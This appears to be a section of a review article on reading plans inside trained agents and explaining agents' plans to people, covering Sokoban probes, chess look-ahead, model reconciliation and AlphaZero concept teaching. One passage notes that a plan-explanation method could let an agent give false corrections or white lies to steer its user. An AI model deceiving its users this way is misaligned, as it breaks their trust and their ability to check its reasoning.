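The edits worked far more often with the probe's weights than with random vectors, which is good evidence that the decoded plan influences behaviour. But the random vectors still worked surprisingly often, and their success rates varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Disturbing the short route was sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The evidence is weakest for box paths in the first layer and strongest in the third.

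Edits could also help the agent. It normally failed all 200 levels in another set because its first push blocked a corridor. Adding an arrow that pointed into the corridor, or one that pushed the box out of the way, let it solve levels without the extra time it would otherwise have needed.

These levels were made for the experiment, and ordinary puzzles are a harder test. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network and tested it on difficult levels from a standard collection. They made the smallest change to the activations that would set the probe's score for the desired answer to a chosen value, then counted how often the agent acted accordingly.

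| Probe | F1 score | Edits that changed the action as intended | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to be pushed | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to be filled | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts well, but editing the activations to change its answer hardly affects the agent, which is the situation the objection describes. The box-direction probe does much better, and it predicts box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 percent accuracy. A display based on this probe would deserve more trust than one based on the agent's decoded path.

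A failed edit doesn't prove that the agent ignores the information. The researchers changed only one square, so the rest of the memory still contained the old plan. Some edits would also have sent a box somewhere it would get stuck, and the agent tended not to follow them. The best-case column allows for this by trying all three alternative directions and counting a success if any works. The average is probably a better guide to whether people can trust a displayed arrow, because the best-case test is more generous.

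### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a way to read the same network without probes. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the board, and they found that 59 of these store parts of paths. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high number means that the agent will push a box right from that square. Separate channels cover the near and the more distant future, so the network can store a second crossing of a square while the first is still to come. A display could use these channels to show more than one arrow per square.

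When the researchers erased what the path channels remembered from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent. By examining the network's weights, they worked out how it forms a plan:

1. The network marks short pieces of path next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
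2. At each tick, it extends these pieces, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

To test the third step, the researchers forced the numbers at a wall to be positive. The network then kept the blocked path and planned a route straight through the wall. The same process may explain why the corridor route disappeared in the earlier example, although nobody tested it on that level. The researchers found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks that they trained independently.

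They conclude that the earlier probes had found "a predictive, not causal representation". Their own edits to the box channels changed the agent's action 86.3 percent of the time, compared with a best case of 82.5 percent for the box probe, but this is not a clear improvement because the margins of error overlap. The difference is much larger for the agent's own path, at 53.2 percent compared with 20.7 percent. Edits worked 99.7 percent of the time on the channels that collect the next action just before the output, but these channels contain little of the plan.

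It is harder to say whether this process is a search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tried and failed to find a value for each plan, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. A year later, Taufeeque and colleagues described the path channels as something like a value function, since competing paths suppress each other according to their strength. But the channels don't record how long a path is. The network usually takes the shorter route because its pieces connect sooner, and the researchers were able to use this to make it take the longer one. The caption "chosen because it is shorter" would therefore usually describe the route correctly but misstate how the network chose it.

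*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) offers weak support for the original findings. Du and Chung gave a group of AI research agents a trained network and asked whether such networks form internal plans. Without web access, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings listed from the original paper, mainly those about probes. They did not discover that the network plans from both ends. The support is weak because Chung worked on both papers, a language model graded the agents' reports by how closely they matched the original paper, and the agents' underlying models may have been trained on that paper.

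### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that, like AlphaZero, uses a neural network to guide a tree search. The network also plays well without the search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network looks ahead when it chooses a move in a single pass through its 15 layers.

The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. If the network calculates this sequence in advance, it should have information about the rook's move while it is still choosing the knight's. The researchers looked for that information at h4, where the rook lands on the third move.

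Their main method is activation patching. They altered the position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the network's preferred move changed but the weaker network's output hardly did. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered position into the network's calculation for the original one. In the tenth layer, patching the third move's target square reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding the altered square and the first move's target square, the most important of the other squares produced an average reduction of only 0.55, enough to lower 50 percent to about 37 percent.

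The researchers also found a component that carries information from the third move's target square back to the first move's. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92 percent accuracy.

These results apply to positions with one clearly winning line that the network finds. They are also weaker when the first two moves have different target squares, as in 17 percent of the puzzles. The opponent's reply left a much weaker trace than the player's own next move, perhaps because the reply was usually obvious. A decoded line may therefore lack the opponent's move, which someone shown a principal variation could check first. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information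 up to seven moves ahead and along more than one line, but that this varies greatly with the position.

The network may find the right line and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations from each layer directly into the part of the network that chooses the move, to see what the network would have played at that stage. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the winning move and a later layer replaced it. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved under similar selection rules.

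An intermediate layer might have picked the right move by luck. To make this less likely, the researchers kept only puzzles in which the network would give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 percent once the position arose. They then repeated Jenner's tests and found similar signs of look-ahead, although the edits had somewhat smaller effects. In 97 percent of forgotten puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

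Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. Steering it away from safe play recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten solutions. This supports the researchers' explanation that a learned preference for safety overrides the solution. The recovery alone is not evidence of look-ahead, because encouraging bolder play would favour many sacrifices whether or not the network had calculated them.

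For anyone displaying decoded plans, a plan that another influence overrides near the output is a more serious problem than an inaccurate probe. Such a plan passes the usual tests because it is in the network and affects the probability of the right move. An accurate display would have to show the network's final preference next to the decoded plan and warn the observer when the two differ.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

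Language models write one word at a time, but they can prepare for later words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. When the first line ended in "grab it", activations representing "rabbit" and "habit" appeared before the model had written any of the second line. The model normally ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" representation, the model ended the line with "habit", and when they inserted a representation of "green", it ended the line with "green". The words leading up to the rhyme also changed to fit the new ending.

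This plan is easy to show because it is a single word, and the reader can check it at the end of the line, but it covers much less than a Sokoban map. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the explanations in the Anthropic study hold only for the prompt examined, whereas an analysis of a network's weights applies to every input. An observer would therefore need a new analysis for each poem.

### Pictures of MuZero's imagined states

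MuZero has an explicit search tree, but the states in the tree are latent. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained versions of MuZero with an added network that turns latent states back into observations. They examined Gomoku, Go on a small board, and three Atari games.

The imagined states became less accurate as the simulations went deeper, and were more accurate in the board games than in the Atari games. The agents still played well, which Guei and colleagues attribute to planning because the search can compensate for some of these errors. A picture of the next move may therefore be a reasonable guide to what the agent expects, but one from deep in the tree may show a position that could never occur.

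Like a probe, a network trained to draw plausible boards can show details that the latent state doesn't contain or that the search doesn't use. Training MuZero to produce states that can be turned into pictures may also make those states more readable than the original program's. In a board game, one can at least compare the picture with the position that the planned moves would produce. A mismatch shows that the world model or the picture is wrong, and editing the latent state would help to find out which.

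Another limit, reported in *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023), is that MuZero's world model was poor at evaluating ways of playing that differed from the agent's own. If an observer asks what would have happened after a different move, the tree may contain an answer, but that answer is least reliable for moves the agent would seldom make.

### Untested on observers

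In the Sokoban and chess studies, the researchers assessed decoded plans with probes, edits and their own reading of examples. They did not test whether seeing the plans helped other people understand the agent better. An observer would have to follow a map that changes several times per move and contains temporary errors.

It would be simple to have people watch a Sokoban agent, pause before a push, and predict the next few pushes with or without the decoded arrows. The levels should include some where the agent misses a shortcut and departs from good play. Leela's forgotten puzzles would test the risk that the decoded line leads people to expect a sacrifice that the network will not play.

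## Answering questions about a plan instead of showing the search

People who look at a plan often have a specific question about it, such as why the robot went through the lobby or didn't take the lift. With a full display, like the tree of the Tug of War agent, they have to find the answer among thousands of states. Several research groups have instead built systems that answer such questions using the search or the world model.

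### A conversation with a tree search

In *Towards Explainable MCTS* (Monte Carlo tree search), Baier and Kaisers (2020) describe a set of commands for questioning a program that plays Connect Four and Breakthrough. Breakthrough is a board game in which each player tries to get a piece to the far side.

| Command | The user's question | The program's response |
|---|---|---|
| Explain decision | Why this move? | Shows the expected line of play and its main alternatives, then compares the move with all the others |
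| Why not | Why not that move? | Compares its choice with a move that the user names |
| Explore | What would you do if this happened? | Lets the user walk through the tree and ask the first two questions at any position |
| Think about | Would more thought change the choice? | Searches the user's move further and reports whether its choice has changed |
| Expect response | What if the opponent always replies like this? | Repeats the search with that reply fixed |
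| Search together | Would my help change the choice? | Repeats the search, stopping at important positions to ask what the user would play |

To answer a "why not" question, the program selects a few positions from the tree, mainly the expected lines of play after each of the two moves, and summarises everything it searched below them. The summaries use events a player would recognise, such as losing a certain piece or completing a certain row of four, and the program counts how many simulations led to each one.

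Suppose the search ran 900 simulations through its chosen move and 100 through the user's, and the opponent completed the bottom row in 270 of the 900 and 55 of the 100. The program can answer that the user's move raises the chance of losing on the bottom row from 30 to 55 percent. This is much easier to follow than a difference between two average values. But the percentages come from simulations that include moves the search tried only once and, in the classic version of the algorithm, random play, so a competent opponent might complete that row every time or never.

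The second percentage also comes from far fewer simulations than the first. The program accounts for this when it ranks moves, because it bases its wording on confidence intervals. It may describe one alternative as possibly equal to the best move and another as definitely worse, a difference that a list of averages would not show.

The first three commands report on a finished search, while the other three let the user test an objection by running a new one. Monte Carlo tree search sometimes neglects a good move because the first few simulations of that move happened to go badly. "Think about" gives the move more simulations, and if the program then changes its choice, the user has found a weakness in the original search. "Expect response" is riskier because the program treats the user's suggestion as a fixed rule. A user who is wrong about the opponent's best reply will get a confident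 explanation of a worse plan.

Baier and Kaisers did not test any of this on users. They leave user studies to future work, along with some questions the commands can't answer, such as why the search didn't explore a particular branch further. The "why not" command would help with some requests from people who reviewed the Tug of War agent, since users can ask it about a move the agent ranked low. But it accepts only one move at a time, so it couldn't answer the reviewers' question about unspent minerals, which concerns a whole class of moves.

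### Correcting the user's picture of the task

An answer can also fail because it addresses the wrong misunderstanding. If someone asks why the robot avoided the corridor, they may not know the corridor is blocked, or they may know but think the robot can climb over the obstacle. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University treats such questions as a sign that the person's model of the task differs from the agent's. Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, calls the remedy model reconciliation, in which the agent finds the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that makes its plan look right to them.

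Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, give the formal version. Let $M^R$ be the robot's model of the task and $M^R_h$ the model that the human believes the robot has. Let $C(\pi, M)$ be the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $M$. An explanation $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of corrections, each of which replaces something in $M^R_h$ with what $M^R$ contains. It is complete if the robot's plan is then optimal in the corrected model:

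$$C(\pi,\,M^R_h+\mathcal{E})=\min_{\pi'} C(\pi',\,M^R_h+\mathcal{E})$$

A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set that meets this condition.

Take a delivery robot with three routes to a room. Its user is wrong about three things.

| Route | In the robot's model | In the user's model |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Blocked; 11 minutes, including time to clear it | Clear; 4 minutes |
| Lobby | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |
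| Courtyard | Door open, path flooded; 9 minutes | Door locked, path dry; 5 minutes if the door were open |

The robot goes through the lobby. The user expected it to take the corridor and thinks it has wasted three minutes. "The corridor is blocked" is a complete explanation, so the robot doesn't need to mention the courtyard. After hearing it, the user believes that the corridor would take 11 minutes and still believes that the courtyard door is locked, which makes the lobby the best route. Neither of the other corrections would work alone, because the user would still think the corridor was clear and took four minutes.

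To find this answer, the program searches through models instead of plans. It starts from the user's model, applies corrections, and checks each time whether the robot's plan has become optimal. Three possible corrections can be combined in only eight ways, but each additional one doubles the number. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore use A*, a standard search algorithm, and first try corrections that affect actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the user expected.

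A minimal explanation can stop working when the user learns something else. Suppose the user later discovers that the courtyard door is open but doesn't know that the path is flooded. The courtyard route now seems to take five minutes, so going through the lobby looks like a mistake again. To prevent this, the robot would have to mention both the blocked corridor and the flooded path. Chakraborti and colleagues recognise the problem but point out that people also leave out facts that an explanation doesn't need.

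The robot could instead avoid the question by doing what the user expects. Clearing the corridor would take 11 minutes, four more than taking the lobby route. Kambhampati gives a similar example from search and rescue, where debris blocks a route that the off-site commander thinks is open. The robot can clear the debris, or take another route and explain why. It can also compromise by choosing a somewhat slower plan that needs less explaining.

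The method requires the robot to know what the user believes. This is plausible when both started with the same map and only the robot has explored since, but less plausible when the user is a stranger. The 2017 paper also assumes that the user can work out the best plan in any model as well as the robot can, and it counts every correction as equally important. In a game such as Connect Four, neither side plans perfectly, and Baier and Kaisers point out that countless faulty models could lead a user to prefer a given move. It is hard to tell from the question "why not b3?" which of these models the user has.

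*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2018) reports two studies that tested the idea. In the first, students received a map and a plan and had to explain the plan to a teammate whose map was different. The researchers wanted to know whether people would correct the teammate's map without being asked. In the second, participants playing the commander could ask the robot for plans and explanations, then judged whether each plan was optimal. According to Kambhampati, the results show that people exchange explanations of this kind and need fewer of them when the robot does what they expect.

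The first study looks at what people say, so it can't show whether hearing it helps. It also told some participants to make sure the plan would be correct and optimal on the teammate's updated map, which is close to the researchers' own definition of a good explanation. The second study comes closer to measuring a benefit, but accepting a plan as optimal is a limited sign of understanding. A better test would give the commander a new destination and ask which way the robot will go. The commander should be able to answer only after learning that the corridor is blocked, not after just learning to trust the robot.

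The difference matters because a false correction can also make a plan look optimal. If the corridor were clear and the robot had gone through the lobby by mistake, "the corridor is blocked" would satisfy the user just as well. The formal definition rules this out by allowing only corrections that agree with the robot's model, but the user cannot check that the robot follows the definition. Kambhampati acknowledges that the same method would let an agent tell white lies, for instance to get its user to eat healthier food.

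### Asking which goals can go together

In the examples so far, the agent already knows what the user wants. But people often discover what they want only when they see what they would have to give up. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues tested a system for this situation in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026). The user selects some goals, a planner looks for a plan that achieves them, and the user asks questions before selecting again.

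The answers come from conflicts and corrections. A conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, though dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. A correction is a smallest set of goals that the user could drop to make all the others achievable. Suppose a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are at the same time. The only conflict is between dinner and the match, and the two possible corrections are dropping dinner and dropping the match. If the parent asks, "Why is dinner not in the plan?", the answer is that it conflicts with the match. These answers depend only on the task, not on how the planner searched or what the user believed beforehand.

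In the experiment, 131 people recruited online had 15 minutes to plan a family's day. They could choose from 19 activities, such as homework, tennis training and a drink with friends, each worth one to three points. The activities had 224 conflicts and 313 corrections between them, and the best possible selection was worth 27 points. That selection left out the drink with friends, one of the most valuable activities. Participants earned a bonus that depended on their best score.

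Sixty-five people chose questions from a fixed list and got answers from templates. The other 66 could type their own questions or click on suggestions from a language model. The model translated each question into a formal one, a conventional algorithm worked out the answer, and the model put it into ordinary English. The model had no information about how many points the activities were worth, so it could not simply recommend the best selection.

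| Average per person | Templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Best score (maximum 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the maximum | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
| Time taken | 14.0 minutes | 13.9 minutes |
| Questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The scores were almost the same. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published spread, runs from about 1.2 points in favour of the templates to 1.8 in favour of the language model, so a large benefit is unlikely. Yet people who used the language model rated the explanations significantly more helpful, both for improving their plans and for making the task easier.

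They did get more information for less work. One typed question could trigger many formal ones, and their 11.4 questions led to an average of 41.7 queries to the algorithm. A popular suggested question was whether any other activities would fit alongside the current ones, which checked all of them at once. The extra information didn't raise their scores, which suggests that the hard part was weighing the trade-offs rather than finding out what they were.

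Fouilhé and colleagues see signs of a benefit in the language-model group. That group seemed to reach good scores after fewer selections, though not in less time, and the difference in scores was not statistically significant. Within the group, people who asked more questions also scored higher (r = 0.33, p = 0.007), which was not true of the template group. But people who try harder may both ask more questions and score higher, so the correlation doesn't show that the questions helped.

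Everyone in the comparison had access to explanations. The researchers left out a group without them because an earlier study by Eifler and colleagues had found that explaining conflicts worked better than explaining nothing. They also excluded anyone who never used the explanations, so we can learn little from the results about people who would rather ignore them. Participants saw which goals each plan achieved but not the plans themselves, so they could learn about the task but not how the planner works or what it would do next.

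A language model between the algorithm and the user can introduce errors. In a check of 100 questions, the system correctly identified the type and topic of 91. The researchers did not measure how accurately it reported the answers.

### What would have to be different

People can also ask what would have made the agent act otherwise. Suppose a robot passes a table on the left and its user expected it to go right. A world model can predict what would have happened on the right, but the user can probably imagine that already. Showing a scene in which the robot does go right, perhaps because a box stands on the left, would be more informative.

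Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, generate scenes of this kind. They start with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and uses it to train its policy, the part that selects actions. The researchers add a reverse world model, which predicts the state before an action from the action and the state after it. They train this model on the agent's stored experience, played backwards. The user names the action they expected, the reverse model produces an earlier state that fits that action, and another part of the network turns that state into a picture.

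The reverse model learns from situations in which the agent took the action, so the picture should resemble one of those. But the agent might not take that action in the exact scene shown, which a designer could check by giving the generated state to the policy. Many scenes could also lead to the same action, and a picture of one of them doesn't show which of its details matter. If the scene has a box on the left and dimmer light, the user may draw the wrong conclusion about which one led to the action.

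DreamerV3 also differs from the chess programs in that it uses its world model mainly during training. When it acts, the trained policy picks the action without a search. The picture therefore shows when the policy would probably behave differently, and is not a record of options the agent compared.

An earlier method did much the same without a world model. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) uses a generative network to alter the current screen of an Atari game so that the agent would choose another action. The researchers tested whether people with no background in machine learning could use the altered screens to identify a flawed agent, and whether these screens worked better than the most similar real screens, found by a simpler nearest-neighbour method. They concluded that the altered screens were useful. The test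 is demanding because people have to notice what the agent ignores, and a realistic picture helps only if it reveals that.

### Explaining an action by what it makes possible

When people explain an agent's action, they often mention what it will do next. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found this in 240 explanations that 30 people wrote about an agent playing StarCraft II. The paper also describes a system that answers "why" and "why not" questions this way. When asked why the agent trained a soldier instead of building a barracks, a simpler causal system would answer that more soldiers help to destroy the enemy. The new system adds that the agent has fewer than the 18 units it needs, and that training soldiers will make an attack possible.

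Ninety people each took part in three scenarios, with a different kind of explanation in each. After asking questions about recorded behaviour, they watched four new clips per scenario and chose what should happen next.

| Correct answers | No explanation | Causal | Causal plus next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking an enemy base | 38% | 50% or 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
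| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The paper gives two different figures for one of the results. The fuller explanations beat no explanation in all three scenarios, but they were significantly better than the simpler causal ones only when the participant and the agent were building together. In that scenario, participants answered a different question, about what they themselves would do next to support the agent. The result is good evidence that knowing an agent's next step helps people cooperate with it, but only indirect evidence that it helps them predict the agent.

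This agent was model-free and had no plan to report, so the researchers drew the causal diagram by hand, trained a network to predict the next action, and used a simple decision tree to imitate the agent's choices. The tree matched the agent's choices 97 percent of the time in StarCraft II but only 68 percent in the worst of five other test environments. A planning agent could report its next step directly from its principal variation, which would avoid most of these approximations.

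### A decision tree compared with text

A decision tree is easy to confuse with a search tree because they look alike. Each branching point in a decision tree tests the present situation, such as whether there is a car directly ahead, and each leaf is an action. The agent follows the tests until it reaches a leaf, and a person only has to do the same to predict what the agent will do. The same decision tree covers every situation and contains no predictions. A search tree starts from one situation and branches into possible futures, so the agent has to build a new one for each decision.

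*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) compared a decision tree with other ways of presenting the same rules for controlling a simulated car on a three-lane motorway. The rules came from a collection of policies that ordinary people had written by filling in a form with 15 boxes, which Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) describe in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*. The car did not plan, and every explanation was faithful because it stated the rules the car followed.

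After a one-minute introductory video, the 231 participants watched four short clips and predicted the car's next few actions, choosing from five options and rating their confidence. They then repeated the predictions while viewing one of four explanations: the tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented version of the text, or a short computer program.

People with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people with the simplified text (p < 0.001), and about 1.1 more than people with the original paragraph (p < 0.01). These estimates adjust for each person's score without an explanation. But people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree (p < 0.05) or the program (p < 0.001). They found the program harder to use than the other three. The explanation did not significantly affect how much they trusted the car.

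The experiment measured how well people could apply rules they had in front of them. A tree suits this task because a reader can follow one path and ignore the rest, whereas they would have to read through a paragraph to find the condition that applies. The experiment doesn't show that people with the tree would remember the rules better or notice a fault in them. It also isn't evidence that search trees help people, since following a path to a leaf is much simpler than comparing predicted futures.

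The advantage may also be mainly for people with some technical background. Tambwekar and Gombolay calculated a second score, from −8 to 8, that rewarded confidence in right answers and penalised confidence in wrong ones. People scored about 2.5 points higher with the tree than with the simplified text. For people with little experience of computer science, however, the comparison shifted towards the text by about 2.2 points. If both estimates come from the same regression, as they appear to, the tree was only about 0.4 points better for these people, and the program's advantage of 1.4 points disappeared. Only 46 participants reported some experience of computer science, so most may have gained little from the tree on this score.

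### Liking an explanation and being helped by it

Tambwekar and Gombolay describe their result as a trade-off between preference and performance, but the evidence for preference is weaker than the evidence for performance. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so nobody chose text over a tree. The tree was rated significantly lower only in comparison with the simplified text, and only on usefulness. Still, a designer who relied on those ratings would have picked the format with which people made fewer correct predictions.

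Liking and benefit also differed in the plan-space experiment, where people rated the language model's answers as more helpful but didn't score higher with them. Typing a question is easier than searching a menu, and people may mistake the saved effort for better understanding. They also couldn't know how they would have scored with the other interface. In the StarCraft II study, however, ratings and results agreed. The fuller explanations received clearly higher ratings in the building scenario, where they also produced the largest gain in correct answers. A designer therefore can't tell whether ratings reflect a real benefit without also measuring performance.

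Ratings matter because they measure whether people will use an explanation at all, and a more accurate format doesn't help someone who won't read it. Some participants in the motorway experiment found the program so confusing that it made them doubt their first answer, and one ignored the text and relied on the video. Tambwekar and Gombolay point to a 2024 study by Silva and colleagues, in which an assistant adapted its explanations to each user. People inappropriately followed the assistant significantly less often when it considered both their preferences and their performance than when it considered only their preferences.

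## What chess and Go experts learn from an engine's search

Most people in the studies so far were new to the agent, and often to its task as well. Professional chess and Go players know their game thoroughly, can follow a line of play without help from an interface, and study engines that play far better than they do. Seeing an engine's search might improve their play. It might also help them understand the engine, such as what it will do next and where it goes wrong. These two gains are easy to confuse, because a player who adopts an engine's ideas will also guess more of its moves.

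### Turning preferred and rejected lines into a concept

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that AlphaZero's network represents many human chess concepts, although it was trained without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people might not have. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

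The researchers paired the line that AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search rated best with explored lines that had lower values or fewer visits. They excluded pairs in which the search rated both lines about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary.

The network produces a list of activations for every position along a line. Let $z_t^{+}$ be the activations $t$ moves into the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ those at the same depth in the rejected one. A concept is a list of weights $v$, one per activation, that scores the preferred line at least as high as the rejected line at every step:

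$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top}z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top}z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

The term $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. Minimising it sets most of them to zero, so the concept depends on as few activations as possible.

Suppose the network described each position with only two numbers. The preferred line passes through (0.6, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.2), and the rejected line through (0.4, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.4). The weights (1, 0) meet the condition using only the first number, scoring the preferred line at 0.6 and 0.8 and the rejected line at 0.4 and 0.5. Weights of zero would also satisfy the formula as printed, so a working program needs a minimum difference between the scores. The layers that the researchers used have 16,384 numbers for each position, and a single pair of lines would leave too many possible answers, so they added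 rejected lines that branch off later in the preferred one. If a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality.

As with probes, a direction found this way may separate good lines from bad ones without being the reason AlphaZero preferred them.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Many of the directions fitted only one position or represented something people already knew. To remove the first kind, Schut and colleagues tested whether a weaker network could learn the concept. They used the weights to find other positions where the same inequalities held, as examples of the concept. The weaker network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in less than a fifth of those positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

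The researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these students improved significantly less than those trained on examples of a concept. But the concept-trained students also did better on random positions, so they may have learned more about the game in general from their examples, as well as the concept itself.

Before this stage, the researchers had already begun selecting for novelty by using only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, a gap that predicts a score of about 61 percent for the stronger side. After the teachability test, the researchers tried to rebuild each concept from activation patterns found in AlphaZero's games, and then from those found in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed another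 27.1 percent, leaving fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates.

"Novel" therefore has a narrow meaning here. Some chess player may already have had the idea, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that its elements are often familiar. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreated it to e3. The reason for the detour becomes clear only a few moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice works only because the pawn's advance has weakened Black's king. Chess players know about provoking weaknesses, but the grandmaster had not seen that this one made such a sacrifice possible.

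### Four grandmasters

The researchers then tested whether people could learn the concepts. The participants were four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles. Each received three or four concepts, with no overlap between players, and went through three phases:

1. The player solved four puzzles for each concept.
2. The player saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
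3. The player solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. The researchers used rejected lines to find the concepts, but the lessons consisted of preferred lines.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
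| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle. (The paper gives this player's gain as 6 percentage points, which would fit 7 of 16. With 7 of 15, it is 9.)

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. That standard error looks too small. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. With these results and the reported average, the ordinary standard error across concepts would be at least about 0.32, if that is what the figure represents. The p-value would then be no lower than 0.02. A sign test, which counts only the rises and falls, gives a p-value of 0.11. Both calculations treat the concepts as independent, although each player contributed results on several.

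There was also no control group, so even a reliable gain could have several causes. By the third phase, the players had more practice with this kind of puzzle. They had also seen a dozen or more solutions in which the natural move was often wrong, which may have taught them to look for something odd. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think that players at this level are less susceptible because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas. Puzzles were randomly assigned to the first and third phases, which prevents a deliberate imbalance in difficulty, but with four puzzles per concept, one set could easily have been harder by chance. The player who started with no correct answers also had the most room to improve.

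The networks had a control condition, but the grandmasters did not. A similar control would have been possible even with four players. Each could have studied AlphaZero's lines for two of the concepts and then solved new puzzles on all the concepts. Practice and a general willingness to play odd moves should help about equally with every concept, so a larger gain on the two they had studied would be evidence that they had learned those concepts.

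The players' comments suggest that they followed at least some of the plans. They called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and, in one case, "not natural". But Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unclear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common, and their descriptions of the concepts are tentative. They propose letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. Baier and Kaisers designed something similar for their Connect Four program.

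### Professional Go after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go involves far more people but no controlled lessons. AlphaGo, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaZero, finished its winning match against the former world champion Lee Sedol on 15 March 2016. DeepMind published games that AlphaGo had played, including 50 against itself, but players could see only the moves and had to guess the reasons for them.

That changed after 25 October 2017, when Leela Zero, an open-source Go engine, became available. Programs such as Lizzie displayed its analysis of any position a player entered. They marked the engine's candidate moves, gave an estimated chance of winning for each, and showed how play might continue. A player could also try a different move and see how much it lowered the estimate.

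Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used these dates to ask what professionals had learned from. They collected about 1.36 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. Their measure, the Human-AI Gap, is the difference between two of Leela Zero's estimates:

$$\Delta = V(s_{\text{engine}}) - V(s_{\text{player}})$$

Here $V$ is the player's estimated chance of winning, $s_{\text{engine}}$ is the position after the engine's move, and $s_{\text{player}}$ is the position after the player's move. If the engine's move would leave the player with a 54 percent chance and the player's move leaves 51 percent, the gap is three percentage points. The average gap across all moves was about 3.5 points and the median was 1.7. The gap is much like the loss in value that Koujalgi and colleagues use to score predictions, except that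 the players were trying to win rather than to guess the engine's move.

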